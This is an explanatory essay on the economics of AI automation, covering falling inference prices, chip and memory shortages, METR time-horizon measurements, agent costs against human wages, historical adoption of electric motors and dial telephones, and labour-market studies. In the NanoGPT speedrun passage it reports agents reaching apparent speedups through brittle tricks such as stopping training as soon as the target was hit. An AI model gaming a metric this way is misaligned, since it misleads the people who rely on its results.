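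A subsidy would have to be enormous to explain most of the fall in prices. If companies charged the full cost of inference at the start, and that cost then fell only 5-fold a year while prices fell 13-fold, they would be charging about 6% of cost after three years. If they were instead charging half of cost by then, cost would still have fallen about 10-fold a year.

There is also some evidence that companies don't sell inference at a loss. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on access to its GPT models is about 50%, so running them costs about half of what customers pay. The price of open-weight models has fallen almost as fast on GPQA Diamond, even though many of the companies that host them have no new model to promote by selling at a loss.

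A company can earn money on every answer and still lose money overall, because it also pays to train new models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If investors withdrew, companies would probably train fewer new models and might raise prices on their best ones. Open-weight models would stay available at roughly the cost of running them, so most of the past price decline would remain.

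Rising list prices for the best models don't show that a subsidy is ending, because new models often need more computing. Some prices have also fallen or held steady. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices in the summer of 2026.

### Scarce chips and memory

Prices could also rise if there isn't enough computing power to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. If the model had to read 8,000 tokens for each request, the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens to read, as in long programming sessions, they could produce only 500 million a second.

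Demand at current prices was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. It was growing about 10-fold a year, while capacity for a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold. Capacity was at least five times demand for short requests, and at those rates demand would catch up in about 18 months. For long requests, demand might already have exceeded capacity.

Epoch AI expects such a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, while everyday users move to smaller ones. The price of reaching a given score could keep falling because small models are improving quickly. The shortage would most affect agents that work through long tasks, the systems that would replace the most labour.

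Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The growth in capacity was still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

Memory is the scarcest input to AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. If its price doubled and nothing else changed, the components would cost 63% more. Epoch AI also found that the four largest designers of AI chips already took more than 90% of this memory in 2025, along with a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. They can't gain much more by outbidding other buyers, so further growth depends on new factories.

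A memory shortage limits how many tasks AI can take over and also affects what each one costs. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight models. The shortage should therefore not prevent the automation of simple work, but it could delay automating work that only the best models can do.

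### Customers who do not switch

The fixed-performance price is what a buyer would pay by moving to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Emberson and Roodman accept that real customers don't do this and so save less. To switch, a firm has to test the new model on its own work, rewrite its instructions and sometimes renegotiate a contract.

A firm can capture most of the fall in AI prices by switching models only occasionally. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a firm that switches every January pays about 2.8 times as much over the year as one that switches constantly. But its price still drops 13-fold each January, so its costs fall at the same long-run rate.

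A firm that never switches models gets almost none of the benefit of falling AI prices. AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing proprietary model, and usually offer a cheaper or better one instead. Zhu compared the prices of the same models over time and found that they fell by only about 7% a year.

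## What AI agents can do and what they cost compared with people

Most paid work takes longer than answering a benchmark question. A programmer might spend a day finding out why a system crashes, because each repair reveals another fault. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would have to manage such work before AI could replace much labour. The best-known record of their progress is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart with Moore's law, but Moore also forecast costs, which the chart leaves out.

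### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that rates an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent is usually several times faster than the person.

To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Agents complete most short tasks and fail most long ones, so the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer. It has this form:

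chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting that chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% time horizon, *h*/4^(1/*b*).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, which makes *b* about 0.77. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about two minutes, so the agent could handle only much shorter tasks in a job that tolerates one failure in a hundred than in a job that tolerates one in two. The two-minute figure is an illustration of the formula, not a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

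An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can still be reliable on some and consistently fail others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could sort the tasks in advance could hand over the reliable third straight away, but otherwise would have to check everything. Running the agent again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

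### How fast the horizon doubles

The horizon has grown from seconds to hours in a few years. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The March 2025 paper found a doubling about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026 METR published a revision with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, but it is much shorter for recent models:

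| Models included | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Time to get from 12 hours to a 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 4 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 1.8 years |

The choice of tasks affects these rates. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on the new ones, with a range of 107 to 161. The models were the same, but the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR warns that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

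Recent models have also become too capable for the test suite to measure their horizons precisely. To put an upper limit on an agent's horizon, testers need tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the suite. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the longest task took 30 hours. Only 31 tasks took 8 hours or more, and people had completed timed runs on just 5 of those, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

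The suite has so few long tasks that luck can change the estimate substantially. If the agent in the example above had solved 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, a difference of about three successes among 31 tasks, its estimated horizon would have been about 20 hours instead of 12. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Todd had used that model's score on another index to predict a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. The 80% prediction was more useful because it was short enough to test with the suite.

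The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new tasks, though models do worse on work that requires judgment.

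### Whether the doubling is speeding up

The shorter doubling times for recent models suggest that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose 90% faster from April 2024, and Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. In a separate test of four measures, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. If that fit is right, progress moved from one steady exponential to a faster one, and the doubling time isn't shrinking continuously. But several curves that keep steepening also fitted well.

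AI progress may have sped up again starting in late 2025. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff between August and October 2026. According to passages quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own capability index, the pace was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

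If the time horizon keeps its past relationship with such indexes, a doubling of their pace would halve the horizon's doubling time. With half the 131-day doubling time, agents that can complete 12-hour tasks would progress to tasks that take a working year in 16 months instead of 2.6 years.

The public can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on the judgment of the people who saw the data.

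Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons the factor of two might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The researchers attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The researchers treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

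OpenAI's data show a much sharper break in the trend. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well successive models predict a fixed sample of text they haven't seen, before any training for particular skills. This measure is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

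That factor of seven is a poor measure of how fast agents are improving. Over the whole slow period, the loss fell by 0.022 a year, or about 0.08 in total. It fell by about that much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, so it must have barely moved between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. In that time, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Similarly, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

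The sudden drop in loss may also reflect OpenAI catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Zvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the evaluation sample is small.

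The Anthropic study is the better source on agents because it measures what models can do. It provides evidence of a moderate acceleration on tasks with checkable answers, at one company over one year.

### Possible but not worth automating

An agent's ability to do a task doesn't make the task worth automating. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) examined tasks that computer vision, software that interprets images, could do. It compared the wages US firms paid for these tasks with the cost of building and running a system good enough to do them. Only 23% of those wages went to tasks that were worth automating.

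"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking food quality takes about 6% of their time, so a system that did all of it would save $14,400 a year, far less than the cost of developing, installing and maintaining one. A chain with a thousand bakeries could spread the development cost across its shops.

Since then, general-purpose models have removed much of that development cost. In the study, a firm needed engineers to collect images and train a system for its task. Today a firm can send a photograph to a model shared by millions of customers for a fraction of a cent. The 23% figure is therefore out of date. But the bakery still needs a camera in the right place, software that acts on the model's output, and someone to fix both. Its yearly saving would pay for 96 hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

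### Whether longer tasks cost too much

Ord warned in December 2025 that the cost of running AI agents on the longest tasks they can do might rise as fast as the length of those tasks, or faster. If both triple each year, the cost of replacing an hour of human work stays the same. If cost grows faster, agents become less competitive with people on those tasks. Time-horizon tests could hide this because testers let spending on each agent rise until its performance stops improving. Ord compared the results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not necessarily practical.

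Ord tested the idea on published curves that show how each agent's horizon grows with its budget. He divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. At their most economical points, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near their limits. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord acknowledged that he had data on few models, and that the curves used rough prices for the OpenAI models, whose high costs accounted for much of the trend.

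A later reply to Ord priced individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. Successful runs near an agent's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share had not risen as horizons grew. GPT-5's median successful run on a task of one to two hours cost $1.29. Even if employers spent no more than 1/32 of the human cost on any task, the horizon they could afford would still have doubled about every three months.

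The two analyses differ because Ord's budget is the most an agent may spend on any single task. Raising that limit helps mainly with tasks much longer than the horizon, and successes on those tasks shift the whole fitted curve towards longer times. Dividing the larger budget by the shorter horizon therefore assigns the cost of a much longer task to a two-hour one.

The price of an individual run is closer to what an employer would pay, so I find the reply more convincing for tasks within an agent's horizon. But pricing individual runs has its own bias, because agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Ord's concern still applies to record-setting results, since the best available model costs more to run each year.

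If the agent's own cost is only 3% of a person's, failures and checking decide whether it saves money. Suppose someone checks every result, and a person redoes the failed tasks from scratch. Let *a* be the agent's cost and *k* the cost of checking, both as shares of what a person would cost, and let *p* be the success rate. Then:

expected cost = *a* + *k* + (1 − *p*)

The agent saves money only if *k* is less than *p* − *a*. With *a* at 3%, the total as a share of the human cost is:

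| Success rate | Checking costs 10% | Checking costs 30% | Checking costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 83% | 103% |
| 80% | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| 99% | 14% | 34% | 54% |

Raising the agent's success rate from 50% to 80% lowers every number in the table by 30 points, while cutting the agent's cost to zero would lower them by 3. For tasks like these, longer horizons would reduce the cost of automation much more than cheaper inference would, because a longer horizon raises the success rate on every shorter task.

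Cheap tasks can still add up to a large bill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up 62% from September. An engineer at $150 an hour costs half as much for an eight-hour day. The researchers don't pay list prices, but they evidently value the tools. They said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. Their spending suggests that people respond to cheap agents partly by giving them more work.

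### The budget at which people become cheaper

METR (2026) has since proposed a measure that includes cost. It applies to work that people can always improve a little further, such as making a program run faster, and compares how much improvement the same budget buys from an agent and from a person. Agents tend to do better on small budgets because they quickly find the easy improvements, but they then stop finding new ones. People start more slowly but keep making progress. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement, and above it a person achieves more for the same money.

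The researchers tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. To price the human work, the researchers interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each entry. Both methods gave a very rough figure of 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, with most of those hours spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain cost about $2,500.

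Six AI models then worked alone from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend over five days. Training times vary by chance, so the researchers reran the agents' solutions many times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, which left both with an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, compared with the 4% that $10,000 would have bought at the estimated human rate.

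The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as ending the training as soon as the model reached the target. The maintainer liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as minor adjustments to settings.

The dollar values depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The ranking of models and the finding that the agents' gains levelled off early depend less on this assumption. All six runs together cost far less than the roughly $250,000 of human work behind the records, but the curves don't suggest that spending more on the same agents would have closed the gap.

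Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper inference would have saved little. METR expects that a better setup would waste less money on these experiments but would not much change the largest speedup the agents could find.

The contest tested agents working alone, while most researchers work with them, and a person who knows when to use an agent should do better than a person or an agent alone. It also left out the newest models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* names Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which came out after the tested models. If agents outperform people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross, so there will be no expenditure horizon. METR would see that as a sign of full automation of research work by many definitions.

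### From tests to real work

The sharpest criticism of time horizons is that the tasks are unlike real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. He objects to the small and unrepresentative group of people who set the human times, and to tasks he considers contrived. He also quotes the benchmark creators' own list of differences from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes.

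METR accepts that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project, whereas an employee would. If they take three times as long as an employee would, every horizon is three times too long, but the growth rate is unaffected. With horizons doubling every 131 days, agents would reach any given level only about 7 months later than the chart implies. The growth rate would be wrong only if the overestimate grew with the length of the task, which is possible because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times.

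The difference between tidy and messy tasks is harder to dismiss. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program tested it. Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from different levels, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

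The November update included some tasks meant to require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored and found to be of no use, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can immediately check whether an answer is right, so progress in coding may carry over only partly to tasks that require judgment.

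Companies have started to publish results from their own work, which avoids the problem of artificial tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed these shares of research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can turn these into rough time horizons by placing each group at the middle of its range and fitting the logistic curve. The 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. This is far below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached on test tasks in February, but the horizon doubles about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. The 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures extrapolate well beyond the data, so they could easily be wrong.

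Naam reaches a similar conclusion about reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted, and that the gap between the forecasts and the results is widening. If he is right, agents are attempting longer work without becoming much more dependable on short work. Under the cost formula above, that would hold back automation because unreliable results need both checking and repair.

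But four months at one company is a short record, and the tasks may not have stayed equally hard, because researchers choose what to give their agents. As the agents improve, researchers probably assign harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also avoid assigning tasks they expect the agents to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are.

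The success rate also varies widely within a single occupation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An agent that costs 3% as much as a person would save money on monitoring if checking its work takes less than 76% of the time a person would need to do the task. For the serving code, the limit is 22%, and checking someone else's code often takes longer than that.

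## How quickly firms adopt automation and jobs change

An AI agent that costs 3% as much as a person saves a firm money only once the firm gives it that person's work. Firms have often taken decades to adopt new machines, even ones that clearly saved money. Electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges are two of the best-documented cases.

### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

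Light bulbs were available by 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881 (History News Network). Yet electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990).

Factory buildings were the main obstacle to electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners therefore stacked the floors around the engine and put machines where the shafts could reach them. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

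The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. An owner could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, build on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But changing the layout often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to scrap it.

Productivity figures show the same delay. David and Wright report in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* that, for about three decades, US manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a shared cause. David attributed about half of the acceleration to motors that drove individual machines, so other causes, such as better management, may also have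 contributed.

Individual factories saw gains sooner. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified raised output and productivity. Average wages at these firms also rose, though the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell. The national figures stayed flat for so long partly because few factories had electrified.

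In 1990, when computers seemed to have done little for productivity, David argued that they were at the stage electricity had reached in 1900, and that the gains would come once firms had reorganised around them. US productivity growth did rise from about 1995, some 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer, and then slowed again about a decade later. This fits David's argument, but two cases are too few to predict how long the delay will be for AI.

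### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

Early telephone operators connected calls by hand, using a wire to join the two callers' lines. An inventor had built a machine to do this by 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't finish converting its network until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company records to study why the switch took so long.

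AT&T had few of the usual reasons to automate slowly. It was enormous, had access to capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic exchanges since 1902. But how it connected calls affected nearly everything else the company did, including its prices, billing, accounts and customer service. Although the switch itself took a few minutes, preparing one exchange for it took two to three years, because the local company had to get regulators' approval, install the equipment, give every customer a new telephone and print new directories.

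The savings also depended on the size of the town. A network of 100 telephones has 4,950 possible connections, while one of 10,000 has about 50 million, so manual exchanges became unmanageable in big cities but worked well in small towns. AT&T automated large cities first and reached smaller places as the equipment improved and the towns grew. In 1940 a Congressional committee was told at a hearing that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but this took another 38 years.

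AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so no rival could force it to move faster. Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation encouraged the investment, because the company could use new equipment to justify higher charges. Still, most firms considering AI today have competitors, which makes a 60-year rollout like AT&T's less likely.

Some technologies spread quickly because their users have to change little else. Farmers soon adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganising their practices. But Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that even a narrow task can be hard to automate if many other tasks depend on it.

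### What happened to the operators

The national rollout of dial service was slow, but each small city switched almost overnight. Similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these abrupt, staggered switches to measure the effect on workers. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's archives for the date each city switched. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. They compared census results before and after each switch with those in cities that had not switched, so they could separate the effect of automation from national trends.

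After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. These had been good entry-level jobs, making up about 2% of employment for women aged 16 to 25. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so the switch may have closed this route into work for 10% to 15% of some cohorts.

Women who already worked as operators often lost out for years. To follow them after they married and changed their names, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. This gave them about 27,000 operators, whom they compared with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later:

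- Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.
- Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Later cohorts of young women did much better. The share with jobs barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, even though the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. More became secretaries and waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for the available workers.

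Employment could still have fallen substantially, however. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, so it includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Wages could also have risen or fallen by 10% without the data clearly showing it.

Displaced operators also had the advantage that most other jobs were unaffected, and some moved to cities that had not switched. But where the Great Depression had weakened demand, job losses outweighed the growth of new work. An AI model can be released in every city on the same day and can affect secretaries, translators and programmers at once, so displaced workers might have fewer places to find work.

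### How far AI has spread

Surveys of AI adoption give very different numbers because they count different things:

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any business function | 25% | Late 2026 |
| The same, with firms weighted by employment | 32% | Around December 2025 |
| Americans who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 |
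| US employees who use it daily | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Companies worldwide where AI contributes to operating profit | 37% | 2026 |

The 25% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by the bureau's researchers, found that the share was 18% of firms but 32% when weighted by employment, because most firms are small and large ones use AI more. The 41% comes from a survey of individuals, which *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) presents alongside the firm data. Workers can use a chatbot without their employer counting it as adoption.

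The two employee figures are from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Only about three in ten of those who use AI at work use it daily. The profit figure is from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. McKinsey reports no increase from the previous year. McKinsey's 37% is higher than the share of US firms that use AI at all, so its respondents probably come from companies that are larger and keener on AI than most.

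In November 2025 the Census Bureau switched from asking firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services to asking whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joins the two series shows a jump that comes partly from the new wording.

Since the change, adoption has grown a little faster than firms expected. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms used AI and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Six months after that period, 25% of firms were using it.

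We can compare this pace with the historical cases by assuming that adoption follows a logistic curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. Going from 25% to 75% adoption means going from one user for every three non-users to three users for every one, a ninefold rise. If the ratio grows by a factor *g* each year:

years from 25% to 75% = ln 9 / ln *g*

| Technology | Earlier share | Later share | *g* | Years from 25% to 75% |
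|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of US factory power | 5% in 1899 | 50% around 1919 | 1.16 | 15 |
| Dial telephones, share of AT&T's network | 32% in 1930 | 60% in 1940 | 1.12 | 19 |
| AI, share of US firms | 18% around December 2025 | 25% in November 2026 | 1.58 | 5 |

By this rough measure, AI is spreading three to four times as fast as motors or dial telephones did, but the comparison overstates the difference. The older figures show how much of the work the new machines had taken over, while a firm counts as an AI user if one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot. If surveyed in 1899, far more than 5% of factory owners would have said they had at least one electric motor.

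In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. Overall, people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, but at work they took it up only about as fast as personal computers. Generative AI had an advantage in this comparison, because firms had to buy and install expensive personal computers, whereas ChatGPT ran on computers they already owned. Equal speed at work despite that advantage suggests that equipment is not the only thing holding adoption back.

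Adoption often brings little benefit at first. In Fortune (2026), Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, describes research on public companies. Among companies whose AI adoption the researchers could trace, three quarters got little benefit and only 5% used it systematically. Cappelli also helped study Ricoh, a digital services company that used AI to process insurance claims. Ricoh cut staff and raised productivity, but Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that the project was "hugely expensive". Claims processing is routine paperwork, so it should be among the easier office jobs to automate.

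### What payroll data show about young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen is the best-known evidence that AI has already reduced employment. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

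The 13% figure excludes the effect of anything that affected all of a firm's workers equally. If a software company lost customers and cut every kind of job by a tenth, the cuts would not count as an effect of AI. But the method can't remove a shock that hit young programmers harder than their young colleagues in other jobs. US interest rates started rising in March 2022, and technology companies then stopped hiring after a pandemic boom. Critics think these events explain much of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern after excluding technology firms, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because other firms employ programmers too.

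In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 US firms. They found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. German manufacturers reduced their workforces in much the same way when they installed robots.

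Two other studies from 2025 found little or no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale examined whether the mix of occupations in the whole US workforce was changing unusually fast and found no clear disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

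These results are more compatible than they seem. Suppose young people in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce. If 13% of their jobs disappear, total employment falls by 0.26%, which would barely change the national mix of occupations. The Danish study could detect small changes in average pay and hours, but it covers chatbots in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone. Danish firms may also adjust more slowly than American ones.

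The payroll study is therefore the best of the three at detecting early, concentrated job losses, but its results are also the most open to other explanations. The Yale study would detect only a large disruption.

### Call centres

Worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the call-centre workers who found new jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

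The Philippine industry association instead says that its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026). This figure and Revelio Labs' estimate can both be right, because the association also counts accounting and other office services, and Philippine firms may be gaining work that companies in rich countries used to do at home. The association also has a reason to reassure clients and investors, while Revelio Labs estimates employment partly from online profiles.

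US call-centre employment is 39% below its earlier trend, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). The share of jobs lost is smaller than that if employment would otherwise have grown. For example, if employment would have risen from 100 to 120 but fell to 73, it is 39% below trend and 27% below where it started. Some of the shortfall may also come from firms moving jobs abroad. The gap is still large, and call centres offer the clearest sign so far that a whole occupation may be shrinking.

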